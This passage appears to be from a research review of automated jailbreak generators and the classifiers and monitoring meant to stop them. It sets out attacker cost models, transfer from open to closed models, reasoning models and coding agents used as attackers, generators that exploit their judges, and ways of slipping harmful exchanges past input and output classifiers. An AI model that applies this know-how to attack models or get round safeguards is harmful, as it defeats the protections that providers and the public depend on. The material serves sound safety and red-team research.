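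| Investigators, by Li and colleagues | Ordinary prompts and replies, then comparisons between its own prompts | Token probabilities | Any request of the kind it trained on |
| VERA, by Lochab and colleagues | A judge's scores for its own attacks | Text replies | One request |

None of these experiments trained a single generator for all requests using only the text replies of a closed model.

### Collapse onto one pattern

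A generator that learns from its own successes tends to lose variety. When one pattern works early, training makes it more common in the next batch, and after a few rounds the generator may write little else. Li and colleagues saw this with the harmful sentences, where the investigator settled on asking the target to repeat the text during preference learning. When they continued preference learning for too long, performance could fall sharply and the investigator began to write gibberish. They attribute this to training on examples that had become too similar.

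Collapse makes repeated tries less useful, since more tries don't help on requests where the one pattern always fails. It also makes the attack easier to stop, since the company has only one weakness to fix. A collapsed generator is also misleading for a company testing its own model, because it keeps finding the same weakness and misses the others.

The penalty for repeating earlier versions largely solved the problem for Li and colleagues. On the 50 harmful requests, the later versions each used a different approach, though they succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the first version. The mixture of versions also reached 98%, with an entropy of 2.08 compared with 0.30 for the first version. Variety also helped the investigator get the target to endorse common misconceptions. One version succeeded on about 85% of them within 25 tries, and three versions with 25 tries each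 reached 93%, though some of that increase must come from having three times as many tries.

Without the variety and naturalness terms in its objective, VERA's success rate in the smaller test was 76.5%, compared with 94.0% at the best setting. Making the terms too strong lowered the rate to 87.5% because the generator stayed too close to ordinary language. Lochab and colleagues also found that stopping after the first success kept the generator from degenerating, which suggests that these terms alone weren't enough to prevent it.

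AdvPrompter has no explicit training term for variety. It trains on samples from a store of the most promising suffixes, so that useful attacks from earlier rounds aren't lost, and it picks tokens partly at random when it writes. This produced enough variety that ten tries did much better than one.

### Exploitation of the judge

A generator can only learn what its judge rewards, so if the judge makes mistakes, the generator will learn to exploit them. This is called reward hacking. On the Bayesian account, even perfect training can't avoid it, because the generator approaches the distribution of texts that the judge marks as successes, whether or not the attack succeeded. When real successes are rare, failed attacks that the judge marks as successes can outnumber them. The generator would then mostly write attacks that fail, but its reported success rate would still be high.

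Rewarding an agreeing opening, as AdvPrompter and the investigators do, has the same weakness, because a target can agree and then write something harmless. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the suffix changed the meaning of a request for help with cyberbullying, and the target responded with advice on preventing it. Their phrase-matching judge counted this as a success. They didn't change the training to address this, but they rescored some results with StrongREJECT. On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's score fell from 33.4% to 22.7% with one try and from 87.5% to 72.8% with ten. The universal suffixes' scores also fell, except for GCG's score with one try, which rose.

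Li and colleagues tried to prevent the problem during training. They required the target to continue after the agreeing opening, since it could otherwise agree and stop. They also added a language model that rated how harmful the full reply was, with examples showing that agreeable but useless replies should get low ratings. They report that investigators still exploited language-model judges in some cases, and suggest giving judges tools or databases for checking replies.

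Lochab and colleagues trained VERA with three different judges. Its success rate was 94% with a HarmBench classifier, 89% with StrongREJECT and 83% with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that better judges give more reliable feedback. But the HarmBench classifier may have done best because its scores are closer to those of the final judge, since their main test also used a HarmBench classifier. They also found that the training judge gave similar scores to ten replies to the same attack. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake every time, and such a mistake is easier to exploit than a random one.

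Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that when the target refuses everything, the generator has almost nothing to learn from because all the scores are about equally low. A low false-alarm rate doesn't help in that case. Search methods have the same problem with resistant models.

### Which parts of reinforcement learning matter

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. VERA is trained this way. Paulus and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, before choosing imitation instead. With PPO, the model learned to attack a single request, but its success rate didn't improve when it was trained on the whole training set. They attribute this to the number of choices, about 32,000 possible tokens at each step, and the rarity of successful suffixes.

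Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, studied a design that gives the agent far fewer choices. Their agent starts from a human-written template and picks one of five ways to change it, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a separate language model makes the change. The program then inserts several harmful questions into the template and sends them to the target. The agent's reward depends on how closely the replies resemble reference answers from a model without safety training. This reward is averaged over the questions, so training favors templates that work on many questions.

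The researchers varied one part of this design at a time. A graded reward is the similarity itself, a number from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no reward is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. All four targets were small open models.

| Target | Plain requests | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
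| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The graded reward did slightly better on the Llama models, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The yes-or-no reward did clearly better on the other two models. When the researchers put open safety classifiers in front of and behind the targets, the graded reward did better in every combination. They suggest that a graded reward helps when success is rare, because the agent would otherwise receive mostly zeros. When success is common, rewarding similarity may lead the agent to elicit replies that resemble the reference but aren't successes.

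Longer episodes, in which the agent makes more changes before starting again, helped on the Llama models, hurt on Qwen3 and made little difference on Tiny Aya. These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that graded rewards and longer episodes are the main drivers of success.

Several other changes did not help. Doubling the number of ways to change a template made the agent worse, probably because it had to learn about more options from the same amount of experience. A bonus for passing a success threshold had no measurable benefit. Replacing PPO with a different kind of algorithm gave similar results. Training on a small sample of questions worked better than training on all 520 in AdvBench, and training on very few worked worst.

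The success measure limits how much these results can show. Mohammedalamen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it was similar enough to the reference answer and contained no refusal words. They avoided language-model judges because studies have found that such judges can do little better than chance on unfamiliar attacks. But their measure is nearly the same as the reward, so an agent that learned to exploit the reward would also get a high score. They also note that some reference answers may be refusals, which could inflate the results.

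### Training the target on generated attacks

A company can use the same generator to improve its defences, because adversarial training needs many varied examples of attacks. Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to write 2,000 attacks each for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and then trained the models to refuse them. On requests the generator hadn't been trained on, its success rate with six tries fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.3 points.

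Those figures are for an attacker who doesn't adapt to the change. When the researchers resumed training the generator against the more resistant models, its success rate rose to about a third of what it had been against the originals. They suggest alternating between training the attacker and the target, but they tried only one round. Both tests used AdvPrompter's own attacks, so they don't show whether the models became more resistant to other kinds of jailbreak. MMLU doesn't measure whether the models started refusing harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

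## Do learned generators make attacks on closed models cheap?

A learned generator saves money only if the attacker uses it enough to recover the cost of training. The number of uses needed depends on that cost and on what each request would have cost without the generator.

### The break-even point

Suppose training costs *F*, a search costs *c*_s per request, and the trained generator costs *c*_g per request. After *n* requests, the attacker has spent *n* × *c*_s on searches or *F* + *n* × *c*_g on the generator. These amounts are equal at

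$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_s - c_g}$$

Suppose training a generator costs $2,000, and an attack costs $5 per request by search or $0.10 per request with the generator. The generator saves $4.90 for each search it replaces, so it covers its training cost after about 408 replacements.

| Requests | Total by search | Total with the generator | Generator cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | $2,001 | $200.10 |
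| 100 | $500 | $2,010 | $20.10 |
| 408 | $2,040 | $2,041 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,100 | $2.10 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $0.30 |

Someone with ten questions would pay 40 times as much for the generator as for the searches. A group that sells answers to many customers could quickly pass 408 requests.

The $5 in this example should be the price of the cheapest alternative that works on the same requests, and that alternative may not be a search. If the attacker already has a universal text that costs a cent to use, a generator that costs $0.10 to use never breaks even. The generator could still be worth training for requests where the universal text fails, or as a replacement once the company blocks that text.

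### Costs that the simple formula leaves out

The formula treats $0.10 as the price of a success, but most generators need several attempts. Attackers also have to judge the replies, replace banned accounts and retrain the generator when the company fixes the weakness it exploits. With these costs included, the average price of a successful answer is roughly

$$C = \frac{F + kR}{n} + \frac{g + j + bA}{p}$$

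Here *n* is the number of successful answers, *k* is the number of times the attacker retrains, and *R* is the cost of each retraining. Each attempt costs *g* to write and send, and *j* to judge. It has a chance *p* of succeeding and a chance *b* of triggering a ban, after which a new account costs *A*.

The average cost of a successful answer is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, *p*. At a 10% success rate, attempts that cost $0.10 each produce answers that cost $1 each. The cost is much higher if some requests never succeed. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 10% of attempts, the other half never succeed, and the attacker gives up on a request after 50 attempts. The attacker then makes about 60 attempts for each success, about 50 of them on requests that can't succeed.

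*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on the two closed Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. A panel of three judge models confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, that is at least 86 attempts per confirmed harmful reply. An attacker who used only the most effective method would need fewer, since many of the attempts used fixed disguises that almost never worked.

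An attacker may be able to save money on judging. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with the same attacker models but different judges guiding the search. The choice of judge made almost no difference when they counted a request as broken if any of 25 attempts worked. A better judge helped only when they kept the single attempt the judge ranked highest. They conclude that attackers don't need an expensive judge during the search. But someone still has to pick the successful reply out of 25, so part of the judging cost moves to the end.

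Judging whether an attack worked takes much less compute when the harmful result is an action. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents that can use tools, where a program can check whether the agent made a forbidden money transfer. That check is also harder for a generator to fool than a model that rates text, but no such check exists for a chemistry answer.

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable, so an answer that looks correct may be wrong. If the performance losses Zhu and colleagues measured translate directly into fewer correct answers, each correct answer would cost about 49% more on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 8% more on Claude Opus 4.6.

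### Bans and patches

The effect of bans is less obvious, because they make searches more expensive too. Suppose, again for illustration, that a search needs 50 attempts per success and a generator needs 10, that judging costs $0.05 per reply, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of losing a $20 account.

| Cost per successful answer | Search | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and sending, at $0.10 per attempt | $5.00 | $1.00 |
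| Judging, at $0.05 per attempt | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Replacing accounts, at $0.20 per attempt | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $17.50 | $3.50 |

With judging and bans included, the generator saves $14 per answer instead of $4, since it needs fewer attempts. However, if the attacker trained it on the closed model itself, the training attempts also needed judging and risked bans. With 10,000 training attempts, this adds $2,500 to the $2,000 price of training and uses up about 100 accounts. The generator then breaks even after about 321 answers, compared with 500 if the attacker pays only for writing and sending. Bans and judging therefore don't necessarily favour search.

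Patches are a bigger problem for the generator. If the company fixes the weakness after 200 answers, the attacker has spent $4,500 on the generator, saved only $2,800 by using it, and has to pay for more training. Retraining the existing generator may cost less than training a new one, but it may also work less well. When Paulus and colleagues resumed training AdvPrompter against models trained to refuse its attacks, it regained only about a third of its original success rate.

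An attacker can train the generator on an open model to avoid making training attempts on the closed one. The attack's success then depends on how well the generator transfers to the closed model.

### Generators trained on one model and used on another

RLbreaker, introduced in *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024), is an early example of the design Mohammedalamen and colleagues later studied, in which an agent learns how to change an attack template. Chen, Nie and colleagues trained a separate agent against each of three open models, then tested each agent and the templates it had produced in training on the other two. GPT-4 judged whether the replies answered the question.

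| Agent trained on | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success on Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 20.0% | 54.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 75.0% | 74.1% | 29.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.9% | 26.9% | 100% |

Transfer between models was substantial but uneven. An attacker who trained an agent on Vicuna and wanted to break Llama-2 would have gained a lot by retraining it on Llama-2. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more sophisticated strategies when trained on a better-defended model, since the agent trained on Llama-2 did well on Vicuna. But the Llama-2 agent did worse on Mixtral than the Vicuna agent did, so a more difficult training target doesn't always produce a better generator. They didn't test whether an agent trained on an open model worked on a closed one.

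ArrAttack provides that test on older closed models. In *One Model Transfer to All*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a search to collect rewritten requests that broke an open model. They also trained a second model to predict which rewrites would still work against a defence that slightly alters incoming text, then trained a generator on the rewrites that this model rated as robust. Training the rating model took only about five hours on one graphics processor, but collecting the rewrites took further work.

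The researchers measured transfer in two ways. First, they took 50 texts that had worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and sent them to other models. The texts worked 74% of the time on GPT-4 and 40% on Claude 3, while the equivalent texts from AmpleGCG, a generator trained on GCG suffixes, never worked on either. ReNeLLM, an attack that uses an existing GPT model to rewrite requests, also reached 74% on GPT-4 without a trained generator, but only 8% on Claude 3.

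All 50 texts had already succeeded on one model, so they probably covered easier requests than a random sample would. The transfer results also appear to use the default judge, which may have overcounted successes. On Llama-2 with defences added, ArrAttack's average success rate was 49.6% under the default judge but 30.8% when GPT-4 judged the same attacks.

Li, Liu and colleagues then let the generator trained on Llama-2 write new attacks for the other models, with up to 200 attempts per request. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reached a 90% success rate within 25 attempts. AmpleGCG did about as well there, but on GPT-4 it stayed below 20% after 200 attempts, while ArrAttack did much better. On Llama-2 itself, ArrAttack needed nearly 175 attempts to approach 95%. The generator writes each attack in a single run, but a request may need many attacks. At a 1% chance of a ban per attempt, 175 attempts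 would get almost two accounts banned on average.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 are several generations old, and Panfilov and colleagues caution that generators trained against one model often transfer poorly to newer models. An old generator may therefore need many attempts for each success against a new release, which would make each success expensive even if each attempt is cheap.

### Trained investigators against Claude Sonnet 4

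In September 2025, the research lab Transluce reported stronger results on a newer closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released earlier that year. Transluce used reinforcement learning to train investigator agents on 48 high-risk tasks, and the agents reached a 92% success rate against the model.

This is good evidence that training can produce an effective generator of attacks on a closed model, but the cost per task depends on how many tasks the generator is used for. A generator that cost $2,000 to train and was used only for those 48 tasks would cost about $42 per task, over eight times the illustrative price of a search. It would be cheap per task only if it also worked on many requests it hadn't been trained on. Success on training tasks can't show that it would, and with only 48 tasks, chance could move the success rate by several points.

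### Reasoning models as attackers

An attacker may not need to train anything. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in a private draft before they reply, and some of them will plan a jailbreak if told to. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four such models written instructions to jailbreak another model in a ten-turn conversation. The four models, which had no special training for this, attacked nine target models using 70 harmful requests.

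The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. It counts a request as broken if any of the four attackers got the most harmful rating from any of the nine targets. That is 36 conversations per request, so the figure says very little about an attack on one particular service. The rates for individual targets are more useful, though each still pools conversations with all four attackers:

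| Target | Requests broken by at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% |

As a control, the researchers sent the requests directly, which worked at most 4.3% of the time on any target. As a second control, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and only four of the 900 replies it drew from the targets got the top rating. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. It clearly isn't sufficient, since the reasoning model Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.9% of the requests across all nine targets. It often revealed its plan to the target or slipped out of the attacker's role.

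Hagendorff and colleagues used a fairly strict measure of success. They averaged the ratings of three judge models on a scale from 0 to 5 and counted a reply as a success only if the average was 5, which requires the top rating from all three. The judges agreed only moderately on exact ratings, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The measure probably excluded some replies that another study would have counted as successes.

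The 2.9% on Claude Sonnet 4 is hard to compare with Transluce's 92% because the tasks and judges differed. But the model was not especially hard to break by other means, since a published attack succeeded on 60% of requests to it in Luo and Han's tests, with up to 36 tries per request. The low 2.9% therefore suggests that an untrained attacker can miss weaknesses that training or a good template would exploit. For someone who already has such a template, a trained generator would have to do better than 60% to justify its cost.

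Hagendorff and colleagues call their method inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. Each conversation has ten turns, far fewer than the 90 queries PAIR could use, which supports their claim. But the researchers developed the attacker's instructions through extensive testing. A non-expert who copied the instructions would skip that work, while someone starting from nothing would have to spend time on it. *F* in the formula is therefore lower than for a trained generator, but not zero.

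The attack may also be easy to disrupt. When the researchers attached a fixed safety instruction to every incoming message, only five of 900 attack messages from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest attackers, produced a top-rated reply. They didn't measure whether the instruction made the targets less helpful, and they didn't let the attacker adapt to it.

### The gap between attacker and target

An untrained attacker's success may depend on how capable it is compared with its target. Panfilov and colleagues tested over 600 pairs of attacker and target, including more than 150 with a closed model as the target. The attackers were open models whose refusal training the researchers had removed. The researchers used four published attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts each, and kept the best method's result for each pair.

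They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, and more capable targets were harder to break. To express the gap, the researchers converted each score to log-odds. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, both as fractions, then

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The log-odds of a successful attack follow a straight line in *δ*:

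$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = k\delta + b$$

The median line across most of the targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The table applies the median line to a target that scores 85%.

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| 62% | 5% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 85% | 31% |

If every request were equally hard, a rise from 5% to 31% would mean that each attempt was about seven times as likely to succeed. Replacing the attacker model with one as capable as the target would then cut the number of attempts per success by the same factor, without any training. A newly released open model can therefore reduce the number of attempts needed to jailbreak an existing closed model, while a more capable closed model increases the number that existing open models need.

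The line predicts some targets better than others. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than it predicted from their scores, probably because of heavier safety training. A curve fitted to targets from the open Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, even though those models were not used to fit it. All of these closed models were more capable than any attacker in the study, so the match doesn't show whether the curve holds for targets weaker than the attacker.

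MMLU-Pro measures general ability, so a generator trained to attack may be far better at jailbreaking than its score suggests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not capture this. They found that attack success correlated more strongly with scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering, and they suspect this is partly because persuasive ability matters. If so, an attacker could train a modest model to persuade and get a higher success rate than the line predicts. This training would be most useful against targets much more capable than any available attacker, because untrained attackers rarely succeed against them.

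Hagendorff and colleagues describe an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models can be used to undermine the safety of others. The results of Panfilov and colleagues partly support this. More capable models are better attackers, but they are also harder to attack, so the balance depends on whether attackers or targets improve faster.

### Coding agents that design attack algorithms

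*Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to write the search algorithms that find jailbreaks, rather than the jailbreaks themselves. Writing these algorithms previously took researchers months or years. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent with access to more than 30 published algorithms and their results. It proposed a new algorithm, ran it, read the score and tried again, for about 100 rounds.

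One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that screens messages for other models. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm succeeded on 48% of these requests, while algorithms from two independent runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%. The published algorithms had apparently overfitted to the development request, since they had done better than the agent's on it.

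The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions contained in text from an outside source. The agent had never worked on this model or task, but its best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after the researchers tuned it with standard software.

Most of the agent's progress came from combining and adjusting published ideas. When it started with only GCG and internet access, it did much worse. The labour it saved therefore depended on years of earlier human work, but anyone can download that work.

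The algorithms in *Claudini* need gradients, and both targets were open models, so the paper did not test an attack on a closed service. The prompt-injection result shows that the algorithms work on new models when an attacker can run them on each model's weights. It doesn't show that the texts they produce transfer to a model the attacker can't inspect. An attacker of a closed model could use a better algorithm to develop attacks on an open surrogate, but those attacks might not transfer.

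### Savings measured on closed models

The clearest measured saving in queries comes from RLbreaker's test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model it attacked directly. Chen and colleagues limited each method to 10,000 queries, including those used to train RLbreaker. GPT-4 judged the trained agent successful on 36.9% of new questions, compared with 10.3% for GPTFuzzer and 9.1% for PAIR, so training was worth the queries it used within this experiment. However, an attack that encodes requests in a cipher and needs no training reached 30.0%, so most of the advantage over PAIR could be achieved without training a generator.

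ArrAttack's results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add direct evidence that an attacker can train on an open model and send the closed one only the finished attacks. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. For closed models from 2025, Transluce measured how often a trained generator succeeds, and Hagendorff and colleagues measured the same for untrained generators. A success rate doesn't show that a generator saves money unless the researchers also measure the cost of searching for attacks on the same requests.

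Other supposed savings are extrapolated from open models. AdvPrompter writes suffixes quickly, but Paulus and colleagues trained it only on open models, whose probabilities they could see. Estimates of the effort needed to retrain after a patch also come from tests on open models. The published results for RLbreaker and ArrAttack don't include the cost of banned accounts, which depends on how quickly a company notices the attack.

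Automated attacks on the newest closed models take little human labour, even without a trained generator. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* reports that an attacker model found the confirmed harmful replies within one or two rounds of refinement, with no human expert. Reliable access costs more than individual harmful replies. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

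The company that owns the model is the most likely to benefit from a generator. It has thousands of requests to test before each release, it can train on the model's probabilities, and it has no reason to ban its own testers.

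## How well do classifiers and monitoring hold?

Most of the attacks described so far faced only a model's refusal training. On a commercial service, the request and the reply usually have to get past other safeguards.

### The layers around a deployed model

Besides refusal training, a well-defended service can have four layers of protection. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. A probe uses a simple formula to check the model's internal activations for signs of harm. The company can also review an account's past activity and warn, restrict or ban its owner.

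Every layer except action against accounts can stop a single exchange. Let *I* mean that the input classifier allows the request, *R* that the model answers it, and *O* that the output classifier and probe allow the reply. The chance of getting a harmful answer is then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(I)\,P(R \mid I)\,P(O \mid I, R)$$

An attack is universal only if this product is high for most requests. If the model always complies when a jailbreak text is added, but the text gets only 2% of requests past the input classifier, the attack works on at most 2% of requests.

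The simplest input filter compares each request with a list of known jailbreaks. It stops people who copy a public attack, but a trained generator can write a new one in seconds that isn't on the list. Loosening the match to catch similar texts also blocks more harmless requests. Training a classifier on generated attacks helps more, though attackers can adapt to that too. A classifier has a better chance if it judges what the request asks for and what the reply contains, because however the attack is worded, the reply still has to include the information the attacker wants, openly or in disguise.

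### How much extra layers help

If two filters failed on unrelated attacks, the share of attacks that passed both would be the product of the shares that passed each. Luo and Han tested 15 defences alone and in combination in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, so their results can be used to check this. The table shows how much each defence cut the success rate of five attacks, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

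| Combination | Cut by each part alone | Cut expected if failures were unrelated | Measured cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input classifiers | 54.0% and 70.1% | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| Two output classifiers | 67.0% and 70.8% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Both pairs together | 82.3% and 83.7% | 97.1% | 94.6% |

The expected figures are approximate because each cut is an average over several attacks and models, but all three combinations did worse than expected. About 5.4% of the original success remained after both pairs, nearly twice the expected 2.9%, so some attacks probably get past several classifiers at once. Extra classifiers at the same stage also added little. A third output classifier raised the cut from 83.7% to 86.7%, and a fourth raised it to 87.6%.

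The strongest combination Luo and Han recommend also rewrites the request before the model sees it. It cut attack success by 97.4%, lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.2%, and added about two seconds to each reply. On the newer GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut success by 100% and 96.3%. It also refused about 8% of the 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in one test. A lighter combination of two input classifiers refused only 1.2% of these prompts and cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%.

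Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success on undefended models and didn't adapt them to get around the defences, so their results are most relevant to attacks by people who reuse published jailbreaks. They also left out the strongest closed models, whose own safeguards had cut attack success to nearly zero in trial runs.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can stop every attack in a fixed test and still fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods they adjusted for each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

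Training against known attacks gave little protection. Meta-SecAlign had let through 2% of prompt injections in a fixed test, but an adapted search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every request. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to each prompt, let through 98% of jailbreaks. Luo and Han had also found that RPO cut attack success by only 2.2%.

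Nasr and colleagues also tested four stand-alone filters, mainly against prompt injection. Their search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. However, the search had access to each filter's confidence score, which commercial services rarely reveal. They also allowed themselves a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack existed, not how much it would cost. The 90% figures therefore don't measure how likely an ordinary criminal is to succeed.

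People did even better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search broke 69%, while the more than 500 participants in an online competition together broke all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, although filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. They recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defences, and that researchers who propose a defence try hard to break it themselves. How much a failed attempt shows about a defence depends on the testers' skill and effort.

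### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how people tried to break its classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone to acquire restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in four steps:

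1. A model without refusal training writes thousands of requests and replies covering both sides of the rules.
2. Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to make them more varied.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones to add to the training data.
4. Anthropic trains one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples of misuse. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because without them the classifiers would block too much ordinary science.

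After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful:

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_1, \ldots, t_k)$$

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens so far, and *y* is 1 if the full reply is harmful. The service stops the reply when the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also interrupts more harmless ones.

Three tests produced the figures that people usually quote for this system, and they didn't all test the same version.

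| Test | Attacks | Result | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty on a prototype | 183 active people, over 3,000 hours, ten questions | No universal jailbreak | Refused about 44% of traffic |
| Automated test of a later version | 5,681 prepared attempts on chemical-weapons questions | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Refused an extra 0.38% of traffic |
| Public test | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats, eight questions | One universal jailbreak | Not reported with the result |

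The prototype survived the private bounty, but it refused 44% of traffic, which is too much for a commercial service. The 4.4% figure comes from a more practical system. However, the automated test used a fixed set of attempts that couldn't adapt to the classifiers, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues criticise. The baseline success rate was also high because the researchers had kept only attempts that worked on a model without refusal training.

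The public test allowed participants to adapt their attacks. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, four participants extracted harmful answers to the eight questions within seven days, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak. The system was therefore hard to break, but a company has to assume that a successful attacker may share the method.

In the private bounty, participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and they submitted 113 reports. In nine reports, the jailbreak got answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. None got more than five answers in full detail. Jailbreaks succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in over 30, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

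Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the classifiers. Some participants softened a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long replies that happened to mention many of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues think many of these replies were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but this was due to a software error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

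The researchers later replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded on a model with no safeguards, 14% on a model with refusal training, 2% after the researchers added an input classifier, and 0.5% after they also added an output classifier. The classifiers blocked far more of these attacks than refusal training did.

### Screening the whole exchange

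Further testing revealed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two such disguises cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

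Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request that led to it. This made the disguises easier to detect but raised the cost of screening by half. To reduce the cost, the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of exchanges passed on, the average cost is

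$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the first two-stage version, *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *e* was about 10%, so *C* was about 0.43 *c*₂. The first stage can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone, because it only passes flagged exchanges to the second stage.

The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As the protected model processes each token *t*, it produces activations *a*ₜ, and the probe turns these into a probability of harm:

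$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. It adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges passed on, the average computation falls to about 0.055 *c*₂, an eighth of what the earlier two-stage system needed.

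For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the second classifier. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, this combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that a model's internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. This may be true, but universal suffixes already change activations enough to suppress refusals, so the claim needs to be tested with attacks that target the probe directly.

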